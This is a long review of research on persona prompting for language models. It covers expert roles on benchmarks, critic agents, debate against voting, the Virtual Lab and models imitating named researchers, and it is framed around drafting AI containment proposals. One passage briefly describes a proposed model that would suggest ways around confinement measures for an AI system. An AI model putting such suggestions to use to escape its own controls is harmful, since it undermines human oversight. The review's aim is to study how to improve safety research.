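MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so one answer can greatly change a category's average. In one example, Mistral 7B correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36 and scored 9 out of 10. When told to act as a mathematician, it miscounted the outcomes and scored 1.5. That mistake alone could lower the model's mathematics average by 0.75, more than any of the changes above.

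### Separate scores for depth and clarity

An overall score can also stay the same while the answers change considerably. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. They compared answers given with no role, with a generic expert role such as "You are an expert economist", and with a more detailed expert prompt from a library of 38. They tested two ways of choosing the detailed prompt. In one, an automatic search picked the prompt closest to the question. In the other, a second model picked from the search results. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

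| Prompt | Accuracy | Expert depth | Clarity | Safety | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.693 | 4.390 |
| Generic expert | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.626 | 4.373 |
| Role chosen by search | 3.986 | 3.896 | 4.514 | 4.780 | 4.349 |
| Role chosen by search and model | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.809 | 4.382 |

Roles made the answers deeper but less clear, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Accuracy hardly changed. The best-chosen roles scored slightly higher overall than no role when users wanted advice (4.403 against 4.376), but lower when they wanted an explanation (4.319 against 4.435). Roles did best in medicine and psychology, where caution and professional framing are part of a good answer. The default Assistant did best in the other four fields, including science and technology.

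The detailed roles also produced longer answers, with more caveats and specialist terms. Xiao and colleagues note that language-model judges can favor longer answers regardless of quality, so part of the gain in depth may reflect this bias.

Human experts can't always judge reliably whether a persona improves a model's answers. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), medical roles raised accuracy by up to about 20% on critical-care tasks and lowered it by about as much in primary care. Language-model judges favoured the medical roles in safety-critical cases. Clinicians agreed only moderately on whether answers were safe, and reported low confidence in 95.9% of their ratings of the reasoning. A test with known answers doesn't depend on such judgements, although it still needs a reliable way to read the model's answer.

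### A reported gain of 44 points

The strongest recent claim in favour of expert roles comes from Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks, using prompts that combined an expert role with an instruction to think step by step. Their baselines were the question alone and the question with only the step-by-step instruction. The role prompts beat the better baseline in about two-thirds of cases, by as much as 44 percentage points.

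However, each published score is for the role and wording that did best for that model on that benchmark. For the open models, this usually means the best of six versions, with two roles in three positions around the question. The best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If six prompts have the same true accuracy $p$ on a test of $n$ questions, and their errors are independent, the expected score of the best one is about

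$$p+1.27\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On AQuA's 254 test questions, the best of six role prompts would score about 73.6% on average even if all six had a true accuracy of 70%. Picking the better of two baselines would add only about 1.6 points. Both gains are probably smaller in practice, because all the prompts are tested on the same questions and their errors overlap. Khan and colleagues ran no significance tests and advise caution about small improvements on small datasets.

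Selection can't explain Gemma 3 12B's 44-point gain on AQuA, from 23.2% to 67.3%. Without the role, the model did little better than guessing among AQuA's five options, yet it solved about 86% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. This suggests a problem with how the scoring program read the answers. The program looks for the earliest token that could be an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, and it may misread a response with an unexpected layout. The role may have changed how the model laid out its answers more than how well it did the algebra.

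The results for the poet role support this explanation. In that role, Gemma 2 9B scored 3.9% on AQuA, far below the 20% expected from guessing. A score that low suggests that the program often found no valid answer or picked up the wrong letter. A change in format can also lower the score for an expert role. On OpenBookQA, a test of everyday science, Gemma 3 12B scored 51.4% with the published role prompt and 85.4% with the plain question.

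Some of the gains Khan and colleagues found may still be real, such as GPT-4.1's improvement from 87.2% to 94.4% on OpenBookQA. To confirm such a gain, an experimenter would have to choose the role and wording using one set of questions and then measure accuracy on a separate set.

### Roles that should lower the score

A low-knowledge role often lowers a model's accuracy more than an expert role raises it. An expert role can help only if the model has skill it isn't already using, and post-training may have left little of that by already steering the model towards writing as a skilled author. A model playing a novice can score lower just by holding back what it knows.

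When Khan and colleagues replaced "expert" with "amateur", scores fell by 0.4% to 20.6% for all six models they tested, on all three benchmarks. This doesn't show that the expert role helps, because the whole gap could come from the amateur role making the models do worse. Only comparing each role with the no-persona baseline can show which one changed the score.

Some newer models hardly respond to low-knowledge roles either. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) gave three small open reasoning models 1,568 multiple-choice questions from school exams, ranging from elementary school to A-level, the exams British students take at about 18. They tested six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher.

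| Model | Accuracy without a role | Average accuracy across the six roles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 89.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 91.6% | 91.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 85.9% | 85.3% |

The role a model played made almost no difference to how well it answered. A model could write like a small child and still solve an A-level problem, and playing a university teacher gave it no noticeable advantage. Two larger Gemma 4 models also scored about the same in every role.

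Explicit instructions had more effect than role titles. Sarapat and colleagues told the models to answer "idk" to any question beyond the role's ability. Accuracy on those questions then fell from 84% to 37% in Gemma and from 90% to 43% in Qwen, but barely changed in OLMo. Gemma and Qwen still had the knowledge but were following an instruction not to use it.

In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of restraint in larger models. They asked models to play 471 people with different levels of cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a first intuition. The test used trick questions, such as how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people answer 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt.

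Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question correctly as every simulated person in all four runs, even when the prompt described someone unreflective. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro made some of the typical human mistakes and partly followed the assigned level, but 49% to 85% of their simulated people still got full marks, compared with fewer than 10% of real people. The asymmetry in earlier studies is therefore now a tendency that varies with the model and its settings rather than a reliable rule.

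### Model size and reasoning training

Size alone doesn't explain why some models respond to personas and others don't. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found that the effect of personas on reasoning tests in the Qwen2.5 family peaked at 7 billion parameters and nearly vanished at 14 billion. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in their models, which included several from the same family.

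Training probably matters more. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is correct. The reward ignores style, so training favours whatever styles of working lead to correct answers. In their idealised version, in which training includes the roles, a role with accuracy $\mu$ before training has accuracy

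$$\alpha(\mu)=\frac{e^{1/\beta}\mu}{e^{1/\beta}\mu+1-\mu}$$

afterwards. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose that $e^{1/\beta}=20$. A role with 30% accuracy would then rise to about 90%, and one with 60% to about 97%. The gap between the two roles would shrink from 30 points to about 7.

The effect was weaker in practice. Oh and colleagues divided accuracy under the worst persona by accuracy under the best, so a ratio of 1 means the persona makes no difference. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ordinary training of this kind raised the ratio only from 0.619 to 0.675. The ratio reached 0.818 when the training prompts included a variety of personas.

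Training the model to imitate reference answers raised the ratio almost as far, to 0.805, but reduced average accuracy from 42.5% to 34.6%. Training methods other than reinforcement learning can therefore also make a model less sensitive to roles, but this doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

Hu and colleagues found a different pattern in two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Every persona improved the models' scores in reasoning, coding, and science and engineering, and an expert in the right field did little better than a random persona. The researchers conclude that the gain came mainly from the longer prompt, which led the models to reason more. In an experiment that compared only the matching expert with no persona, the gain would have looked like an effect of expertise, so an unrelated persona of the same length is a useful second control.

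Of these experiments, the one by Ji and colleagues used the most recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Expert roles raised expert depth, meaning how expert an answer reads, by almost 20 points in both the smallest and the largest Qwen3.5 models they tested, with 4 billion and 397 billion parameters. The effect evidently doesn't fade with size in that family. Expert depth rose by 7.7 points in GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for correctness and for completing the task properly both fell by almost 5 points, though the correctness scores depend heavily on the judge.

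Those tasks were open-ended, so they don't show whether a role increases the number of right answers. Weatherhead and colleagues tested mid-2026 models but asked them to reproduce human levels of reflection, not to act as experts. None of these experiments gave expert roles to the strongest models of late 2026 on questions with known answers. The earlier results give little reason to expect a large gain, especially on questions that those models already answer well.

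### From exam questions to research

Tests with known answers mostly measure recall and short reasoning. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to recognise the correct answer among the options. Someone proposing a new way to contain an AI system has no list of options and may first have to work out which threat matters. Luz de Araujo and colleagues deliberately used only tasks with verifiable answers and left generating research ideas to future work.

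Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. A user who asks for fifty containment ideas might need only one to be good. A persona could leave the average quality unchanged and still produce an idea that the default Assistant rarely proposes. Accuracy scores don't measure whether personas make a set of ideas more diverse.

Small losses in accuracy could also matter more in research than in an exam. If a proposal depends on ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get all ten right 60% of the time. At 93% per step, that falls to 48%, although a model that checks its own work would catch some of the mistakes. A test with a few hundred questions could easily miss a two-point difference in accuracy per step.

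The experiments are most useful for testing whether an expert title helps a model recall facts it otherwise wouldn't. If calling a model a "physics expert" doesn't help it answer physics questions, calling it a "veteran alignment researcher" probably won't help it recall more about sandbox escapes. A role may still lead a model to mention something it knows but would otherwise leave out, such as the warning about fluid treatment in the sepsis example from Ji and colleagues. A multiple-choice question about fluid treatment wouldn't measure this benefit, because the question would already bring up the subject.

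## Critic, opponent and mixed-role personas

Assigning a role might affect a model's criticism more than its recall. Assistants tend to be sycophantic, so a model may recognise a flaw in a proposal but not mention it. Telling the model to act as a hostile reviewer could bring out the objection, but so could asking, without assigning a role, "what is wrong with this proposal?" A fair test would therefore compare an adversarial persona with a plain request for criticism rather than a request for a general opinion.

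### Assigned critics

People are often poor at playing devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews research in which people who had to argue points they didn't believe made superficial arguments, and teammates disliked them for constantly disagreeing. If a language model plays the role, no team member has to risk being disliked. In an experiment by Chiang and colleagues that the paper cites, a model playing devil's advocate improved groups' decisions on risk-prediction tasks under some conditions.

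A model can sound more critical without changing its verdict. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) strengthened a sceptic persona inside the network instead of assigning it in a prompt. This reduced sycophancy about as well as methods designed for that purpose. In one example, a user wrote as the philosopher John Locke and asked the model to evaluate his empiricism. The unmodified model flattered him and the sceptic version "respectfully" disagreed, but both gave the same answer when they had to choose between two options.

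An assigned opponent may also have no effect on the outcome. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) had agents with different personas debate and draft a constitution, with one playing an adversary called the Hegemon. Two of the six model families couldn't sustain this role, and the adversary had no measurable effect on the result in any of the six.

Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, isolated the effect of roles more carefully. Three copies of a model worked together on competition mathematics problems as a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer. In another version, the researchers kept the same turn order and maximum number of calls but removed the roles, telling each copy only that it was one of three agents solving the problem together. In both versions, the third copy decided when to submit an answer to an evaluator that had the solution and gave a hint after each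 wrong answer.

The roles divided the work. Without roles, all three copies gave their own final answer in at least 85% of first rounds; with roles, they did so in at most 12%. But in two of the three models, the first submitted answer was right about as often without roles as with them, and in the third it was right 5 percentage points more often without them. The Reviewer could send an answer back several times before the first submission, so its criticism could have improved that answer.

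With Gemma 4 31B, the team without roles recovered from a wrong first submission to find the right answer 61% of the time, compared with 22% for the team with roles. The Reviewer often withheld approval, so its team received fewer hints. In 84 of 316 failed runs, that team never submitted anything. Yang and colleagues think the Reviewer may have withheld approval because a model told to critique will look for flaws. When the team kept its roles but submitted an answer every round, with or without approval, its recovery rate on a sample of 400 problems rose from 20% to 61%.

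The role therefore made the third copy stricter without making the team's first answers more accurate. Strictness may still be useful for reviewing a containment proposal when no evaluator knows the answer, but its value depends on how many of the objections are valid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 proposals have a serious flaw. A reviewer simply asked for criticism catches 18 of them and wrongly faults 7 sound proposals. A hostile reviewer catches 24 and wrongly faults 21. The hostile reviewer finds six more flaws, but nearly half of its objections are mistaken, and somebody has to check 45 objections instead of 25.

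There is some evidence that role labels can affect whether a model corrects a false claim. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, changing only the role label on an identical false claim changed the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 points. But none of these experiments compared a hostile reviewer persona with a plain request to find the flaws in the same proposals, so they don't show whether a model given the persona finds flaws it would miss with the plain request.

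### Ideation, critique and revision

Some systems use criticism to improve ideas as well as to judge them. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (Ueda, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of this approach with GPT-4o mini. A program first finds papers on a topic and picks ten at random. The model reads them, proposes five ideas, criticises the ideas and revises them in response. The critic can be the same agent that proposed the ideas or a separate one. Another program removes near-duplicates, and the remaining ideas become full proposals.

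The researchers ran ten versions of the loop on seven AI topics, including safety, and generated 7,000 ideas. Their baseline was a single agent that criticised its own ideas once. GPT-4 ranked the proposals from each of the other versions together with proposals from the baseline. A version that does as well as the baseline should supply half of the top-ranked proposals.

| Version | Ideas left after removing duplicates | Share of top 10 | Share of top 40 |
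|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No critique | 69% | – | – |
| One self-critique (baseline) | 77% | – | – |
| Three critiques at once | 80% | 41% | 50% |
| Three rounds of critique | 85% | 52% | 50% |
| Critic from another field | 76% | 55% | 52% |
| Proposer from another field | 81% | 45% | 49% |

Criticism made the ideas more varied even without special roles, and further rounds increased the variety. Giving the proposer a persona such as "Physics-AI" added about as much variety as a second round of critique, apparently without the extra model calls. A fourth critic or a fourth round added little or nothing.

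The varied critics were specialists from other fields, not opponents. Ueda and colleagues conclude that these critics made the proposals more feasible, but GPT-4 only chose the better proposal in each pair and didn't score feasibility separately. The advantage was also small. Across the seven topics, 55% of the top ten is about 38 or 39 proposals out of 70, and 70 coin tosses would often land that far from 35 heads. No human rated the ideas, and the researchers warn that using one model as the judge could bias the results.

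### Debate against voting

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, then read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds. The final answer is normally the most common one. A simpler method is voting, which samples several independent answers and picks the most common. If debate works because the copies learn from each other, it should beat voting alone.

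*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a model and three forms of debate. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 72% alone, 74% with the best form of debate and 77% with voting. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. Voting also used fewer model calls than debate.

They explain this with a model of debate in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds one for each answer it reads. Let $p$ be the probability that an agent gives the right answer, $A$ the size of its tally and $N$ the number of answers it reads. If the other agents are also right with probability $p$, the agent's expected probability after reading them is

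$$E[p_{\text{new}}]=\frac{Ap+Np}{A+N}=p$$

Debate moves the agent towards the truth in some cases and away from it in others, with no change on average. Voting improves accuracy because independent mistakes partly cancel out. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time.

The formula assumes that agents count answers without weighing the arguments for them. Debate would help if agents could reliably recognise a better argument. When Choi and colleagues made agents keep any right answer they reached, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%, but this required knowing the right answers in advance.

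Giving the copies different professions had mixed effects. When the copies voted on answers, a team that included a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 94% on school mathematics, the same as a team without roles. On medical questions, voting scored 82% with roles and 79% without, and the best debate with roles scored 84%. Choi and colleagues take this to suggest that personas suited to a task may help.

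Voting also did about as well as debate when researchers gave both methods similar amounts of computation. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared three copies of a model debating for three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers. Across 23 open models and four sets of questions, accuracy averaged 80.4% for a single answer, 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for voting. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as voting, because the copies kept rereading each other's answers. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), debate and voting stayed within 0.7 points of each other at six token budgets.

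Adding personas lowered the average accuracy of debate to 81.9% in the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues. Three nearly identical personas reduced accuracy the most, by 4 to 7 points on three of the tests, and a more varied trio recovered part of the loss. The models were fairly small. The personas were also deliberately eccentric, such as a "Zen master communicating in koans", so a security engineer's role might reduce accuracy less.

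Models can do better by revising their answers alone than by debating. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), three small models corrected their own answers without seeing any others. On hard academic questions, they scored 3 to 6 points higher than the same models in a debate and used less than half as many tokens.

Debate may be more useful when the copies have different information. In *PACE* (2026), debate did no better than voting on ordinary exam questions when both used the same number of tokens. Debate scored about 7 points higher on a task that split the relevant facts between agents, but this gain is an upper bound because the comparison used far fewer voting samples. For a containment proposal, giving one copy the network design and another the incident records might therefore help more than calling them an engineer and a sceptic.

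These comparisons use questions on which many samples can agree. Fifty containment proposals will all be different, so nobody can pick the most common answer. Extra samples of such proposals help only if somebody can recognise the best one, and a critic built on the same model as the proposer may miss the same flaws.

### The Virtual Lab

The strongest case for scientific roles is the Virtual Lab, which Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in July 2025. A human researcher gives a problem to an agent acting as principal investigator, which works out what other agents the project needs, according to Stanford University (2025). Freethink's *Inside the “Virtual Lab” where AIs and humans collaborate* explains that the human sets an agenda and a number of rounds for each meeting, and can include a Scientific Critic.

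The team had to design nanobodies, small proteins that work like antibodies, against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. It started from four known nanobodies and built a procedure for improving them. One program rated possible mutations, another predicted how the altered protein would fit the virus, and a third estimated how strongly it would bind. The agents produced 92 designs in a few days, and humans wrote only about 1% of the words in the discussions.

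*Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that bacteria could produce more than 90% of the designs as soluble proteins in laboratory tests. Two designs gained the ability to bind recent variants, one to both JN.1 and KP.3 and the other to JN.1. Binding doesn't show that a nanobody would stop an infection, but it is an experimental result that expert-sounding text alone could not have produced.

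It is much less clear how much the roles contributed. CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* reports that agents with different roles did better than a single agent. James Zou, one of the senior researchers, called the critic "quite essential" and said it reduced hallucinations. Kim and colleagues add that groups of generic agents repeated themselves and often failed to settle on a strategy. Neither account includes figures or details on whether the comparison used the same number of calls.

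Reviewers on PREreview, a site for open peer review, criticised the preprint for not comparing its system with ChatGPT alone or with the same prompts without the agent structure. They also noted that humans had to correct errors, including basic problems with reading and writing files. They thought the critic was helpful but could lead the team to wrong conclusions without human oversight.

*ST-Bench* (2026) points out that developers test scientific agent systems on narrow case studies suited to each system, so no common standard measures what teamwork contributes. When researchers do remove a role, they often remove its work too. Without its analysis agent, the system for analysing public data in *PublicAgent* (2025) lost 76% to 100% of comparisons with the full version. That shows the value of a dedicated analysis step, but an agent without a professional title might have carried it out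 just as well.

*AutoScientists* (2026) removed the analysts from a team of agents that ran machine-learning experiments. In a single run of each version, the full team found 11 improvements in 71 experiments and the reduced team found 7 in 50, so their success rates were almost the same (15% and 14%).

### Different personas and different ideas

Much of the benefit people credit to roles could come from extra samples, extra steps or a direct instruction to criticise. The clearest exception is variety of ideas. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, and had GPT-4o do the same in several sets of 99 sessions. One set used no personas. Another gave each session a different creative persona, such as the founder of a fitness company, and a third gave each session a different, randomly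 chosen ordinary persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

The researchers had a language model sort every idea by health goal, psychological need and type of product, and counted the distinct combinations. They also tried a procedure without personas, in which the model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then expanded them. They later repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

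| Source of about 990 ideas | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|
| No persona | 89 | 68 |
| Revised titles, no persona | 162 | 144 |
| Creative personas | 164 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas and revised titles | 264 | 263 |

The human participants produced 208 combinations. GPT-4o with ordinary personas therefore matched them, and the newer model came close. Both models generated the same number of ideas as in the sessions without personas. Raising GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, did not have the same effect. An increase from 1 to 1.5 raised the count only from 89 to 97, and at 2 the text was often garbled.

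Personas and revised titles work well together because they fix different problems. Separate sessions without personas tend to start from similar ideas, and different personas give them different starting points. But an ordinary persona also makes each session more repetitive, which revising the titles corrects. In GPT-4o, each further idea added an average of 1.02 new categories without a persona, 0.88 with an ordinary persona, and 1.07 with personas and revised titles.

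The benefit comes from using many different personas. Fifty sessions that all start with "you are a veteran alignment researcher" would share one starting point, so they might gain little variety. Deng and colleagues measured how varied the ideas were but not how good they were, and the ideas were for fitness products, a very different subject from containment.

Still, variety can be worth some loss of quality. Suppose each distinct containment idea has a 1 in 100 chance of being sound and useful, and that fifty ideas from the default Assistant overlap so much that only twenty are distinct. The chance of getting at least one sound and useful idea is then $1-0.99^{20}=18\%$. If different personas make all fifty distinct, that chance rises to 39%. Even if the personas also halve each idea's chance of being sound and useful, the overall chance is still 22%. The user then has to find the good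 idea among the fifty, and there is little evidence so far that giving a model a critic's role helps with that more than simply asking it for criticism.

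## Models that imitate a named researcher

A researcher's published work gives a model much more information than a title like "critic". It shows which problems the researcher thinks matter, which arguments they reject and which mistakes they keep finding in other people's proposals. A user can put this work in the prompt or fine-tune the model on it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. Several people interested in alignment have therefore proposed or built models of particular thinkers.

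### Proposals and early attempts

A user of LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, proposed a project called "MIRI as a Service", which would fine-tune the best available model on the writings of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, and repeat this whenever a better model came out. Users could describe their measures for confining an AI system and ask for ways around them, or submit their own solution to alignment and ask how it might fail. The first version was just a long prompt asking ChatGPT to imagine being the world's top alignment expert, with a background in security and a set of opinions about AI risk. One commenter suggested having the imitated researcher answer the same questions as the model and rate how good a substitute it was.

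*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes a method that uses book-length prompts. Turchin built a model of himself from about 300,000 tokens of facts, starting with those that best predict his behaviour. He added about 800,000 tokens of memories, mostly from diaries, and samples of his chat messages. When the model got something wrong, he added a fact or a rule and tried again.

After about a month of work in 2024, Turchin estimated that the model imitating him got 70% of facts about his life right and captured 20% of his style and personality. He rated its ability to produce brilliant insights at nearly zero. He tested this by asking it for interesting tweets, which were mostly banal and got no response when he posted them. On complex questions, where a researcher's help would be most useful, the model often dropped the character and answered as the default Assistant, with knowledge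 that Turchin doesn't have. However, Turchin was scoring a model of himself, mostly alone, and much stronger models have come out since.

A more favourable report came in 2025 from a user who runs a replica of themselves on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 8 megabytes of their own writing. The user thought it was the first model that could sometimes think like a particular person instead of only copying their style, and said it helped generate and criticise ideas. They didn't expect genius-level insights from it that year. This is testimony from someone who works on such replicas and was judging their own, without comparing it to a model given no persona.

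The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a more limited proposal in *Virtual Comments*. LessWrong authors would get simulated comments on their drafts from well-known users of the forum, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano. These comments would disappear when the author published the post. If even a language model can predict an obvious criticism from Yudkowsky, the author may as well address it in advance. Gwern also hopes that imitating sharp critics would counteract the sycophancy of the default Assistant persona.

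Gwern suggests fine-tuning a model on the forum's posts and comments, along with their karma, the score that other users' votes give them. Asking this model for high-karma comments in order to get good ones could lead it to invent evidence, because highly rated comments often contain strong evidence, such as personal experience. For example, a simulated Gwern might claim to have tried the author's idea a hundred times without success, which would be very valuable to know if it were true. One possible remedy is to have the model write the comment first and predict its karma afterwards, so that the software can discard comments with low predicted scores. The model would then no longer be prompted to write a high-scoring comment, but one with invented evidence might still get a high prediction.

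### The Dennett experiment

In the best-known test of such an imitation, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones. Participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the model's four.

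The 25 experts on Dennett's work identified his answer 51% of the time, above the 20% expected from guessing but below the 80% that Schwitzgebel and colleagues had predicted. On two of the ten questions, at least one of the model's answers got more expert votes than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well, at 48%, while ordinary participants were close to chance.

The experts could tell the difference to some extent. They chose Dennett's answer 51% of the time and each machine answer only about 12% of the time on average. Suppose that an expert either recognises the real answer, with probability $r$, or guesses at random among the five. Then

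$$r+(1-r)\times0.2=0.51$$

which gives $r\approx0.39$. On this simple model, the experts recognised Dennett in about four cases out of ten and guessed in the rest. That was an impressive result for GPT-3, a model from 2020 that is far weaker than current ones.

The experts judged which answer was Dennett's, not which was true or new. Originality could even count against the model, because experts recognise an author partly from what he has already written. When they picked a machine answer over Dennett's, they were judging it more typical of him, not better philosophy.

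The test is also a limited measure of how closely the model resembles Dennett. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that it was not a Turing test, in which a judge can ask follow-up questions, and that some of the model's answers were far from Dennett's views. A single answer can match his vocabulary and tone but express a position he didn't hold.

### Digital twins of survey respondents

An experimenter can test whether a model's answers match those the imitated person actually gave, rather than only whether they sound like that person. Social scientists have done this on a large scale with digital twins, models that simulate particular people using detailed information about them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They built most of their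 twins by giving GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins and 1,784 real participants then answered the same new questions.

Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how far each twin's answer was from the person's, as a share of the scale:

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\text{average distance between twin and person}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is $1-1/6=0.83$. They also calculated the correlation across participants for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

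| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The detailed information improved the correlation but made almost no difference to accuracy. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Correlation can improve without accuracy improving because twins can rank people correctly but still get their scores wrong. If two similar people answer 2 and 4, twins that both answer 3 are each off by one point. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are also each off by one point, but they put the two people in the right order.

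Peng and colleagues name five distortions. The twins varied less than real people and stayed too close to the model's default answers. They relied on demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They favoured certain opinions, such as trust in other people and in technology. They were also too rational and too well informed, for example showing perfect knowledge where the participants made mistakes. The study later appeared in *Science Advances*, and Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* lists the same five distortions in the published version.

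More recent evidence is more favorable to simulation. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and also surveyed them. The current revision of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5. Given only demographic facts, the model matched 60.4% of a person's answers on the General Social Survey, a survey of American attitudes, which is hardly better than the 59.3% scored by always choosing the most common answer. Given the interview and other survey answers, it matched 72.8%. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers, so the extra information closed about two-thirds of the gap between the model with only demographic facts and people's own consistency.

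The newer model may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but probably not all of it. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither did better overall than GPT-4.1. The difference in questions may matter more. Although Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the information in the prompt, people's life stories and other opinions still reveal a lot about their views on politics, religion and family. They reveal less about how people act in unfamiliar situations. In economic games with real money, the same interviews and surveys didn't improve the predictions, and the simulated people remained too rational.

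### From survey respondents to researchers

The survey results can't be applied directly to a well-known researcher. The participants in these studies were private individuals, and the model's only information about them came from the prompt, whereas an alignment researcher may have published a million words on the user's question. Researchers also give reasons for their views, which a model can apply to a new case more easily than a rating on a scale. But the twins' main weakness was a tendency to give the default answer, and people usually want to simulate a researcher because that researcher thinks differently from others.

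A twin that knows more than its subject is a poor tool for predicting what voters will do, but the extra knowledge may be useful in a simulated research critic.

In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models imitate individual AI researchers. They collected papers by 217 prominent researchers and ran their main experiments on 100 of the researchers, whose papers PhD students had annotated by hand. For each researcher, they set aside the papers on the most recent topic and asked models to predict how the researcher would approach a problem from that topic. GPT-5 nano then scored each prediction from 1 to 5 for its similarity to the approach in the real paper.

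| Papers in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3.48 | 3.64 |
| Another researcher's | 3.27 | 3.49 |
| The researcher's own, on earlier topics | 3.42 | 3.62 |
| The researcher's own, on the new topic | 3.59 | 3.72 |

Models given a researcher's earlier papers did better than models given another researcher's papers (second and third rows), but no better than models given an empty prompt (first row). The gap between the second and third rows may exist only because the wrong person's papers distract the model, so it is doubtful that the models learned something about how each researcher thinks. On separate scores for consistency with the researcher's habits of thought, GPT-5.1 gained at most 0.1 points from the earlier papers.

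Three PhD students also read 100 outputs for each method. They found that when GPT-5.1 had the researcher's earlier papers, it transferred the researcher's way of thinking in 2% of cases. In 51%, it only imitated the earlier research, for example by reusing a specific method on a different kind of problem. The students agreed with one another only moderately, and a published introduction is a tidied version of how its author thought. Still, imitation should work best for these researchers, since they have long publication records and work in a field the models know well.

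Fine-tuning didn't solve the problem either. Gu and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on individual researchers, and the similarity scores hardly changed. When they trained one model on all the researchers together, its wording overlapped more with the real papers, but Qwen's similarity score fell from 3.41 to 2.99. A larger model trained on more text might do better, but this result is a warning for projects like "MIRI as a Service", because a model can learn an institute's vocabulary without learning its approach to problems.

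Choosing among options is easier than producing an approach from nothing. *MirrorMind* (2025) tested models of 200 scientists by giving each one the scientist's recent papers and ten short summaries of other papers, then asking which of the ten the scientist wrote next. With a structured memory of the scientist's publications, GPT-4o mini chose correctly 52% of the time, against 42% without the memory and 10% by chance. The recent papers probably explain the high score without the memory, and therefore most of the success with it.

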